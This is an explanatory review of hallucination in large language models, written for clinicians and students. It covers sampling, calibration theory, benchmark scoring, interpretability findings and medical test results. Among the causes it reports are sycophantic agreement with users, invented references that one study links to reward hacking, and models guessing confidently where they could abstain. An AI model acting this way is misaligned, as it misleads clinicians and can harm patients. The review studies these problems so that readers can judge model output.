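# Hallucination in large language models, and what clinicians and students need to know to judge it

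## What hallucination is and how a language model produces it

Hallucination is output from a language model that reads as plausible but is false, or that has no support in the source it should follow. Examples include a made-up journal reference and a drug dose that no guideline recommends. These errors are hard to spot because they are usually written as fluently and confidently as correct statements.

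A large language model, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a program that produces text using statistical patterns learned from an enormous body of existing text. Clinicians encounter these models in general chat tools, software that drafts consultation notes and services that answer clinical questions, according to *Artificial intelligence in medicine* (2026), an explainer for doctors in the *Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine*. A false sentence from any of these tools can end up in a prescription, a patient's record or a student's beliefs about a disease. Many authors conclude that clinicians and students need a basic understanding of how the models work.

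### How a model writes

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Drawing a token is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. A one-page answer takes several hundred rounds.

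The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, developers have the model predict each next token in a huge collection of text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, so that the tokens that really came next become a little more probable. If many documents link hypertension with stroke, the model learns to give "stroke" a higher probability in text about hypertension. The procedure rewards predictions that match the text, without checking whether the text is true.

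A model can therefore leave out information that is missing or rare in its training text. *Artificial intelligence in medicine* gives the example of a dairy farmer in California with an influenza-like illness. A model whose training text ends in late 2024 may leave H5N1 avian influenza off the list of possible diagnoses. A model may also miss a rare disease because few documents mention it. For example, it may not suggest pneumonia from *Chlamydia psittaci*, a bacterium that people catch from birds, unless the user mentions a sick parrot.

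Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training then tunes it to answer helpfully. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note that developers often also aim to reduce hallucinations at this stage, but argue that the usual ways of scoring models leave many in place.

### A toy example: one dose, three figures

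Suppose a doctor asks about an imaginary drug whose usual adult dose is 50 mg, and the model has so far written "The usual adult dose is". Suppose each candidate figure is a single token, and the model assigns a 62% probability to 50 mg and splits the other 38% between two wrong figures.

| Next token | Probability | Expected count in 100 answers | Sentence on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (right) | 62% | 62 | The usual adult dose is 50 mg once daily. |
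| 500 (wrong) | 23% | 23 | The usual adult dose is 500 mg once daily. |
| 5 (wrong) | 15% | 15 | The usual adult dose is 5 mg once daily. |

Although the right answer is by far the most probable, more than a third of the model's answers are wrong, and the doctor sees only one answer.

The three sentences read equally well because they differ in only one token. The opening words were written before the software drew the figure, and "mg once daily" fits after any of the figures. The screen doesn't show the 23%. Once the software has drawn "500", that figure is part of the text on which every later token depends. If the doctor then asks about a reduced dose for kidney disease, the model may well start from 500 and offer 250, with a sensible-sounding reason.

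Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answer is right. A model that attached "62% sure" to answers of this kind would be well calibrated if 62% of them were right. The sentence in the table has no such number, and most readers will take it as a plain assertion.

*Artificial intelligence in medicine* advises clinicians to put the same clinical question in two different ways and see whether the reasoning stays consistent. If the two answers in the toy case are independent draws, they agree 46% of the time (0.62² + 0.23² + 0.15²). When they agree, they are right 84% of the time, compared with 62% for a single answer, but about one agreeing pair in six is still wrong.

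Lowering the temperature makes the answers more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. At the lowest setting, the software always picks the most likely token, so the doctor gets 50 mg every time. That answer is right only because the most likely token happens to be right. If the 62% fell on 500 mg instead, the doctor would get the wrong dose every time. Repeating the question would not reveal the error, because the answers would all agree.

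Real models behave in both ways. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model's answers to a question about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. Under identical instructions, the model sometimes gave KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, a different mutation of the same gene. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

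Farquhar and colleagues' method uses this scatter. It samples several answers to one question, groups those that mean the same thing and measures how widely the groups spread. A wide spread means the model might easily have given a different answer. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, the measure scored 0.79 at telling wrong answers from right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers infer from this that arbitrary errors made up a large part of all errors, at least in the models they had in 2024. They acknowledge that the method cannot catch the swapped-label case, where the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

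### What "predicting the next word" leaves out

A language model outputs one token at a time, but it can prepare for tokens well ahead. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, reported tracing the internal activity of one of its models as it wrote a rhyming couplet. A representation of the final word, "rabbit", was active before the second line had begun. When the researchers suppressed it, the line ended in "habit" instead. Kalai and colleagues argue that, statistically, producing one word at a time is no more significant in a model than in a human speaker, and that the errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of language.

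The Anthropic researchers also found something closer to a mechanism for hallucination. In the model they studied, a circuit that is active by default makes the model decline to answer, with a reply such as "I don't have enough information". This is called abstention. A question about a famous person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" features, which switch the circuit off. An unknown name, Michael Batkin, leaves the circuit on, and the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model consistently stated that Batkin plays chess.

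The same error can happen without any interference. A name may be familiar enough to switch off the default even when the model has no other information about the person, and the model then produces a plausible invention. The same might happen with a drug whose name is common in the training text but whose dose in renal failure is rarely mentioned, though this is an extrapolation, since the experiment used people's names and not drugs. The researchers caution that their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

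Two additions have changed how models answer. One is retrieval, in which a search step finds documents and gives them to the model, so that the answer draws on them as well as on the weights. In the toy example, a page of prescribing information containing "50 mg" would raise the probability of the right token well above 62%, but not to 100%. The search may also return the wrong page, and the model can still garble the right one. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, review this literature and conclude that retrieval reduces hallucination without removing it. They add that a displayed citation may raise a reader's trust by more than it raises accuracy, because showing a source is easier than checking one.

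The other addition is reasoning written out before the answer. The model first generates intermediate steps, sometimes at great length, and then produces its conclusion from text that includes them. This often gives better answers, but the Anthropic findings suggest that the steps are not a reliable record of how the model reached its result. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model produced the textbook explanation of carrying the one. The traced computation ran along two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other fixing its last digit. When asked for the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes reported a calculation of which the researchers could find no trace. When given a hint at the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to steps that would lead there. A tidy chain of clinical reasoning may therefore be worth reading as an argument, but it is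 weak evidence of how the model reached the diagnosis.

### The kinds of error

Researchers usually classify a hallucination by what the output conflicts with.

A factual error conflicts with established knowledge about the world. The infectious-disease paper *Black Box Warning* reports a serious one from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. The authors asked it for a management plan for a patient with HIV and cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection of the membranes around the brain. Its detailed, well-organised plan recommended starting antiretroviral drugs at once. A randomised trial had shown that immediate treatment raises mortality in these patients compared with waiting. The authors thought a non-specialist might find the plan perfectly appropriate.

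A faithfulness error conflicts with the text the model was given or adds something that is not there. For example, a model might draft a plan that prescribes amoxicillin, which is a penicillin, from a chart that records a severe penicillin allergy. Amoxicillin may be a good drug for the infection, but the plan contradicts the chart, so a reader has to check the chart to find the error. The same standard applies to automated summaries of consultations. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) proposed a taxonomy of errors for these summaries.

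Kalai and colleagues use the related terms "intrinsic" for output that contradicts the user's prompt and "extrinsic" for output that contradicts the training data or the outside world. Their intrinsic example is a simple counting question. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials.

An omission is a relevant fact in the source that the model leaves out. A discharge summary might list five medicines correctly but omit the sixth, the anticoagulant warfarin. Every sentence in that summary is true, so it makes sense to count omissions separately from hallucinations, though a missing medicine may harm the patient more than an invented one.

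Invented citations need separate attention because readers rely on citations to check a model's other claims. A student who asks for trials of a new antibiotic may receive an author, journal, year and title, all in the correct format, for a paper that does not exist. Heydari and Sadat Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, point to a subtler variant in which the reference is real but irrelevant to the claim. A quick search will reveal that a paper is invented, but students have to read a real paper to find out that it is irrelevant.

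In a reasoning error, the facts may all be right but the inference wrong. *Artificial intelligence in medicine* describes a patient on high-dose corticosteroids who has a cough but no fever. Steroids suppress fever, so its absence means little, but a model that associates infection with fever might still lower the probability of pneumonia. This example is an illustration, not a test result, but it shows why checking each fact against a textbook can miss the error.

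A medical hallucination is any of these errors, except omissions, that could alter a clinical decision. The output may be factually wrong, logically inconsistent or unsupported by authoritative clinical evidence. A tenfold overdose meets this definition, unlike a wrong birthday for a computer scientist. Many errors are less clear-cut, and reviewers have to judge what "could alter" means. For example, a wrong year for a tetanus booster might change a decision, while a wrong year for an old appendectomy rarely will.

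### The dispute over the word

"Hallucination" comes from psychiatry, where it means a sensory experience without an external stimulus. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that the word implies that the machine perceives, and perhaps that it is conscious. A language model has no senses. They prefer "confabulation", which describes how some patients with dementia or brain injury supply false details without knowing they are false or meaning to deceive. *Black Box Warning* also predicts that clinicians will find that word more recognisable.

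"Confabulation" is a better fit, but it still likens the model to a human mind, since a patient who confabulates has a memory that has failed. Smith and colleagues acknowledge the danger of making the machine sound human, but then compare language models to an unchecked left hemisphere of the brain and human oversight to the right, a comparison that seems to invite that danger.

"Confabulation" also has a narrower technical meaning. Farquhar and colleagues use it only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, like the sotorasib example, and exclude errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them. Their definition covers the 500 mg answer in the table but not the swapped-label version, which was wrong every time at the lowest temperature. Smith and colleagues would presumably use the word for both.

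The 2026 review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* uses "fabrication" only for the creation of sources, data, documents or testimonies that do not exist, and specifies that the term does not imply a human-like intent to deceive by the model. A person who knowingly presents the fabricated material as genuine evidence, however, is deceiving others.

In 2024, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow argued that "bullshit" is a better word than "hallucination". They took the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom a bullshitter, unlike a liar, does not care whether a statement is true. They argue that a model is built to produce convincing text, so it is indifferent to truth even when its output is correct. They distinguish "soft" bullshit, which requires only that indifference, from "hard" bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead the audience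 about the speaker's aims. They are confident that models produce soft bullshit and more tentative about whether they produce hard bullshit.

One advantage of this view is that it shows right and wrong answers coming from the same process, as the 62 right and 38 wrong answers do in the toy example. The word "hallucination" is misleading because it suggests an occasional malfunction in a machine that otherwise works reliably.

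Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, replies that Frankfurt's concept is moral and depends on an ulterior motive. An actor rehearsing lines is indifferent to their truth but is not bullshitting. Routledge also argues that a system can track truth indirectly without understanding. A compass responds only to a magnetic field but still helps a walker find north. Similarly, the most probable next word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is "Juliet", which also makes the sentence true.

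The compass comparison seems right for topics that the training text covers well, but weak for those it barely covers, because the model has little to respond to. Anthropic's tracing work fits somewhere between the two positions. The model had an internal signal that helped separate questions it could answer from those it could not, which is more than indifference. But a familiar name could trigger the signal even when the model lacked the facts.

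None of these words is neutral, but "hallucination" has largely become the standard term through use. If we use it only to describe the output, we assume nothing about what goes on inside the machine.

The lack of an agreed definition matters more when people measure how often hallucinations occur. Müller and colleagues cite one survey of usage across fourteen bibliographic databases, which found no consistency, and an audit of 103 papers on language technology, which found that the meaning shifted. In a hypothetical set of 100 visit summaries of 20 sentences each, reviewers find one invented statement in each of six summaries, one contradiction of the visit in each of four others, and one important omission in each of fifteen more. From these same summaries, a team that counts only inventions reports a rate of 6%. Adding contradictions makes it 10%, and adding omissions makes it 25%. A team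 that counts inventions and contradictions per sentence reports 10 in 2,000, or 0.5%.

Heydari and Sadat Alavi ran into this difficulty in their review of the medical literature. They screened 2,051 records and included 21 sources, only five of them empirical. They did not pool the numbers because the definitions, models and outcome measures varied too much. To interpret any single figure for how often models hallucinate in medicine, a reader needs to know what counted as an error and what the denominator was.

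### Terms for the person reading the answer

Whether a hallucination does harm depends partly on who reads it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without adequate checking. It usually leads to over-reliance, or accepting wrong advice, as when a doctor prescribes 500 mg because the screen gave that figure, though the correct dose is 50 mg. Under-reliance is rejecting right advice, as when the doctor discards a correct 50 mg because the model was wrong about something else last week. A useful intervention has to reduce over-reliance without simply increasing under-reliance.

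Foundational AI knowledge is a basic working understanding of how a model is trained, how it produces text and when it tends to fail. *Artificial intelligence in medicine* says readers need not become computer scientists, and *The Clinicians' Guide to Large Language Models* (2025) asks clinicians to be aware of the basic risks, above all hallucination.

AI literacy is the set of abilities needed to understand, use and evaluate AI, and foundational knowledge is one part of it. Heydari and Sadat Alavi include the ability to recognise a doubtful response, to verify sources and to tell persuasive language from clinically valid information. People can verify sources without knowing how a model works, and a student who can explain sampling may still paste an unchecked reference into an essay.

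## Theory: why the errors arise and why they persist

Sampling explains how a wrong dose reaches the screen, but not why training leaves probability on wrong doses or why later tuning fails to remove it. The best-developed answer to both questions comes from a preprint that Kalai and colleagues posted in September 2025, when three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. They published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), in *Nature* with an added experiment. They argue that pretraining produces some hallucinations even when the training text contains no errors, and that the usual way of grading models then helps these hallucinations persist.

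### From writing answers to judging them

The argument about pretraining links writing a valid answer to classifying a given answer as valid or not. After decades of study, computer scientists know a good deal about when classification fails. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a base model is a poor classifier, it must also write many wrong answers.

To prove this, they turn the language model into a classifier. Take all the plausible answers of some kind, and let V be the number of valid ones and E the number of errors. Now set a test in which half the items are valid answers, appearing as often as they do in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. The classifier accepts an answer if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and rejects it otherwise. The theorem is:

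error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's own answers that are false. The misclassification rate is the share of test items the classifier gets wrong. V/E is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to the accepted answers with how often those answers occur in the text.

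The factor of two comes from tracing the classifier's mistakes back to the model. If the classifier accepts a false answer, the model must produce that answer with a probability above 1/E. The answer makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, so the mistake is at least twice as large in the model's output. If the classifier rejects a true answer, the model has given that answer too little probability. If the model is calibrated, the missing probability must be on other rejected answers, almost all of which are false.

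The bound can be very close to the actual error rate, as it is for a model that has no information about someone's birthday. If the model spreads its probability evenly, each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. The classifier therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and misclassifies half the test cases. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 50% − 1/364 − 0, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%. With a misclassification rate of 10%, a hundred wrong answers for each right one and a δ of 2%, at least 17% of the model's answers must be false.

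The bound is informative only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If the model gave the accepted answers too much probability overall, scaling those probabilities down by one constant would improve its predictions of the training text, so training tends to make that correction. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 are consistent with this. The model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, and less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers.

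This is why Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They point out that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by having it look up answers to a fixed set of questions in a database, use a calculator for arithmetic, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense because it isn't designed to reproduce the range of human text.

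The theorem doesn't depend on why classification fails. Sometimes the model is a poor fit for the task. For example, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", apparently in part because it receives the word as four tokens rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Models also copy errors from their training text, but the theorem excludes this cause by assuming clean data. The paper also analyses a third cause, facts that follow no pattern, which is probably the most important one for medicine.

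### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn spelling from patterns, but it can't infer a person's birthday from their name. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate from the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training examples divided by the total number of examples.

The count relies on an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing. If a naturalist nets 1,000 butterflies and 200 of them are each the only one of their species in the net, about 20% of the next catch should belong to species not yet seen. In the same way, the number of facts that appear once in the training text indicates how many other facts of that kind never appeared. In Kalai and colleagues' summary of the result, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

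The full formula is weaker, because it subtracts three terms:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. The table shows the calculation for birthdays, assuming a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration.

| Training examples (N) | Deduction for 2/E | Deduction for sample size | Minimum error rate |
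|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 90.3 points | none |
| 1 million | 0.5 points | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.5 points | 1.5 points | 18.0% |

The paper also proves that a calibrated model can get close to this minimum. With 100 million examples, a suitable algorithm would err on at most about 20.1% of questions.

The same arithmetic suggests why rarely used drugs are a problem. If the training text contained 1,000 dosing statements, with 90 about each of ten common drugs and one about each of 100 rarely used drugs, the singleton rate would be 10% overall. It would be zero among the common drugs, so the theorem would set no minimum error rate for them. Among the rare drugs it would be 100%, which suggests that most further questions about rare drugs would concern ones missing from the training text, although a sample of 1,000 is far too small for the formal guarantee. A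 model could therefore perform respectably on average but very poorly on the questions that a specialist in rare diseases asks. A condition known from a single case report poses the same problem.

Medical facts are less arbitrary than birthdays, though. The theorem assumes that each right answer is a random pick from the alternatives, unrelated to the other answers. But the dose of a little-used beta-blocker is somewhat related to the doses of similar drugs, and most inherited enzyme deficiencies are recessive, so a model can often do better than the theorem suggests by following the pattern. Following the pattern will mislead it when a drug is an exception. Exact figures, trial dates and the names of particular mutations are closer to birthdays. The theory is a good guide to where errors will be most common, but it can't supply an error rate for clinical questions, because nobody has counted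 the singletons in the relevant text.

Experiments support the general relationship. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns ran controlled simulations in which hallucination rose roughly in a straight line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. They also gave extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, which made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucinations. This is consistent with the formula, in which a larger δ lowers the minimum hallucination rate.

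Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, question an assumption in the original version of this theory, that every statement missing from the training text is equally likely to be true. In science, some unseen statements are much more likely to be true than others. They trained models on materials science and gene regulation data, varying the share of facts that appeared only once, and tested them on results from after the models' knowledge cutoff. Models trained with more of these facts consistently made more correct predictions. On their account, a model that generates statements beyond its training text produces both discoveries and hallucinations, in a ratio that depends on how many of the plausible candidates are true. If half are true, it makes one discovery for each hallucination. Removing rare facts from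 the training text would therefore also reduce discoveries.

The singleton count also fails to explain invented references. Papers get cited repeatedly, so few should be singletons, as Kalai and Vempala noted in the original result, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The 2026 paper suggests that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. That is plausible, but it is a conjecture added to explain a case the count gets wrong.

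### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain when it would otherwise guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare models, discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer and guessing can only raise the score. A guess with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 points on average, while abstaining earns 0.

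Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, marks answers out of ten. Under its instructions, "I don't know" would probably score 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations can score 5 or 6.

Comparing models by accuracy alone can hide a large difference in how often they are wrong. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, the OpenAI models o4-mini and GPT-5-mini got 20.6% and 16.0% right. But o4-mini got 76.8% wrong and GPT-5-mini only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini abstained on most questions. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, o4-mini would score −56.2 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini −4.8.

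Penalties for errors are an old remedy, familiar from school examinations, and the right size follows from the confidence one wants to demand. Let p be the chance of being right and L the points lost for a wrong answer. A guess then scores p − (1 − p)L on average, and an abstention scores 0. To make guessing worthwhile only above some threshold t, set the two equal at p = t:

t − (1 − t)L = 0, so L = t/(1 − t)

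For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives 2; the journal version corrects this.) A guess with a 60% chance of being right now scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so abstaining is better.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Average score of a guess that is 60% likely to be right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 0.6 | guess |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | guess |
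| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | abstain |

Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the penalty for errors in the question, which they call an open rubric. Models respond to such statements. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that errors carried no penalty, its abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, while its accuracy rose to 21.8% and its errors to 76.7%.

They then tested a simple safeguard on four leading models from late 2025. Each model answered a question twice, checked whether the two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but lowered accuracy for all four models, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who judged models by accuracy would therefore have reason to leave it out. Under open rubrics, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. Without it, all four models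 scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but how widely it applies is less certain. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that the argument is stronger for multiple-choice tests, where even a blind guess has a decent chance of being right, than for open questions, where it depends on the model having some idea of the answer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers. They also infer that leaderboards have made deployed models guess more, but they do not demonstrate it. Their experiment shows which models a scoring rule would favour, but they did not train any model under a different rule.

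### Raters who prefer confident answers

Human ratings can also push a model towards confident answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training, people choose the better of two answers. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then tune the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. A rater who can't check a dose may well prefer "50 mg once daily" to "I'm not certain; please check the label", and tuning will then make the confident kind of answer more likely.

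Raters also prefer answers that agree with them. Müller and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues (2024), who documented sycophancy, a systematic tendency to agree with the user, in five deployed assistants. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* warns that sycophancy is most dangerous when researchers present their own interpretation and ask for criticism. If a doctor asks whether a rash "looks like shingles", a sycophantic model will tend to say yes. *I-CALM* (2026), a paper on incentives for abstaining, cites two earlier studies as evidence that tuning on human feedback can also amplify overconfident language.

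Post-training can worsen or reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues list several methods, including tuning on human feedback, that have reduced hallucinations such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The effect seems to depend on whether the people or programs scoring the answers can tell a true answer from a merely convincing one.

References are a good test because they look the same whether or not the paper exists. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) registered predictions in advance, then put 900 questions about US case law, scientific papers and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models, saved at different stages of training. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the base ones, a difference of 47.8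 percentage points, and the pattern held in all three fields. Naboulsi also trained a simple scoring program on the surface features of citations, without information about which were real. It scored the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, largely because that output contained more citations.

These results fit the idea that models learn to satisfy a scorer who counts references and never looks them up, but they do not prove it. One registered prediction, that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, failed. Naboulsi acknowledges that ordinary instruction-following might explain the results, since a tuned model asked for references will supply some. The automated checker also sometimes failed to confirm real works, so part of the measured fabrication may be false alarms. Still, the study suggests that invented references have more to do with post-training than the singleton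 theory implies.

### Whether any model could avoid hallucination

In 2024, Xu and colleagues separately argued that no model of any kind can be free of hallucination. According to Müller and colleagues' summary, Xu's group defines hallucination as any disagreement between a computable model and a computable "ground truth", and proves that every model must disagree with the ground truth somewhere.

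*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the proof. Every language model is a computer program, so one can list all of them in order, and one can also list all possible questions. If the correct answer to question 1 is defined to differ from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 to differ from model 2's, and so on, then every model is wrong at least once. Mathematicians call this technique diagonalisation.

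A second proof uses the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. If a model answered yes or no to all such questions and made only a finite number of mistakes, a programmer could store the corrections in a table. The model and the table together would then solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, any model that answers all these questions must make infinitely many mistakes.

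These results are broadly sound but have little bearing on clinical practice. The first relies on a truth defined only to contradict the models, which has nothing to do with pharmacology. Neither result establishes how often models hallucinate. Mohsin and colleagues describe hallucination as "pervasive rather than exceptional" because each model fails on infinitely many inputs, but those inputs could still be rare, just as there are infinitely many multiples of a million but they make up only one in a million whole numbers.

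The proofs also leave little room for abstention. In the halting argument, the only possible answers are yes and no, and in the diagonal argument, "I don't know" is a failure whenever it differs from the defined truth. In a summary for general readers, Kalai and colleagues write that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer those questions.

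A model that always abstains never hallucinates, but it is useless. Kalai and colleagues cite other theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce some valid output. The makers of a medical tool have to decide how many correct answers they will give up to avoid a wrong one.

### What researchers find inside the models

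To decline a question sensibly, a model needs some internal sign that it lacks the answer. Anthropic's tracing work of March 2025 found that refusal is the default, and that features marking a name as known suppress it. A name that is merely familiar can activate these features by mistake, so the model may respond even when it lacks the answer.

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers a question or abstains. They tested ten fairly small open models on three sets of questions, including some about passages that lacked the requested information, as a chart might lack an allergy history. Just before each reply began, they compared the model's scores for the most likely first token of an answer and the most likely first token of an abstention. The difference between the two scores distinguished answerable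 from unanswerable questions much better than chance. Even so, the models favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions (11% to 41% across models).

The researchers traced this decision to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5%. Components in earlier layers build up a push towards answering. Others, in later layers, push back towards abstaining, but often too weakly to reverse it. Nguyen and colleagues therefore describe hallucination as a failure of control rather than knowledge. That description suits their questions, which nobody could have answered from the material given, but it fits less well when a model has never encountered a drug.

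Models also make errors on facts they have learned. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, asked three open models each general-knowledge question six times and kept those that a model got right every time. They then asked the same questions with different surrounding text, such as an instruction to be accurate or a few typing errors. Between 3% and 14% of the answers became wrong. One model had consistently named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

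To check that the knowledge was present in the models, the researchers shifted each model's internal activity in a direction associated with true answers. This corrected up to about 21% of the errors on facts the model had previously answered correctly, and less than 8% of those on facts it had never got right. The difference supports their distinction between the two kinds of error, although most errors in both groups remained.

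Simhi and colleagues report that some errors on known facts came with high confidence, with figures of 9% to 43% across models and settings. These errors are a problem for the singleton theory, which concerns facts that a model lacks, and a bigger problem for any safeguard that treats confidence as a sign of knowledge.

### Training models to abstain

Researchers are now trying to train models to abstain from answering. An early method, R-Tuning (2024), instructed models to say "I don't know". TruthRL (2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward truthful behaviour, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) treats abstention as a policy for the model to learn. Other approaches leave the model unchanged and add a filter that decides whether to release each answer.

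Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network of this second kind on the activity of the components they had identified. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own preference did, and it cut needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5. The gains carried over to question sets not used in its training and to models of up to 35 billion weights, which are still small by the standards of the leading commercial systems.

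Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which tuning on new information at first reduced hallucinations and later increased them. The same could happen when a company tunes its model on missing facts about rare diseases.

Abstention also depends on a reliable measure of uncertainty. The method in *I-CALM* needs one when the model answers, but the measure is misleading when the model is confidently wrong. Simhi and colleagues found that existing safeguards with good average results did disproportionately badly on these errors. A detector they trained specifically on confident errors outperformed the general methods by only 1% to 5%.

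## Tests of models on medical questions and records

In studies of medical questions and records, measured hallucination rates range from zero to 82%. Much of that spread comes from differences between the tests. In one, a model might answer a question about stroke care, while in another it has to notice that a case mentions a blood test that doesn't exist. Models have also changed quickly, so the date of a result matters nearly as much as the number.

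### General models and medical models

In 2025, researchers used tasks from the Med-HALT benchmark to compare 11 models, seven general-purpose and four specialised in medicine. In the benchmark's three reasoning tests, a model has to judge a suggested answer that may be wrong, notice when none of the options is right, or recognise a nonsensical question. Four memory tests concern PubMed, the main index of medical papers. In one, the model has to give a paper's title from its PubMed number.

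The median general model gave hallucination-free responses 76.6% of the time, and the median medical model 51.3%. The team's test statistic implies that, when each general model is paired with each medical model, the general model did better in 27 of the 28 pairs.

These figures don't mean that a quarter of a general model's answers to doctors are false. Few doctors ask a model to recite PubMed numbers, which are arbitrary. Med-HALT's standard score also does little to discourage guessing. It gives one point for a right answer and subtracts a quarter of a point for a wrong one, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 20%, and a blind guess among four options has a 25% chance.

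Medical training may still be useful despite these figures. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* similarly reports that medical models, apart from MedGemma-27B, did no better than several general ones. According to the paper, however, the models also differed in generation and scale of training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of medical tuning. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, the paper on Google's MedGemma models, reports a 500-fold difference in computing cost between MedGemma 4B and the most expensive model it compared. A small medical model may therefore be a reasonable choice for a hospital that wants to run one on its own computers, even if a large general model makes fewer errors.

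The 2025 team also asked the models to write out their reasoning before answering, which reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 87.6% to more than 97%. The researchers think the written steps let a model check itself. They may be right, but Anthropic's tracing work is a reason not to treat the steps as a reliable record of how the model reached its answer. Many newer models reason before answering by default, so the instruction probably helps them less.

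Physicians who examined the remaining errors attributed 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than gaps in knowledge. If they were right, most of these errors could persist even if the model were given every relevant fact.

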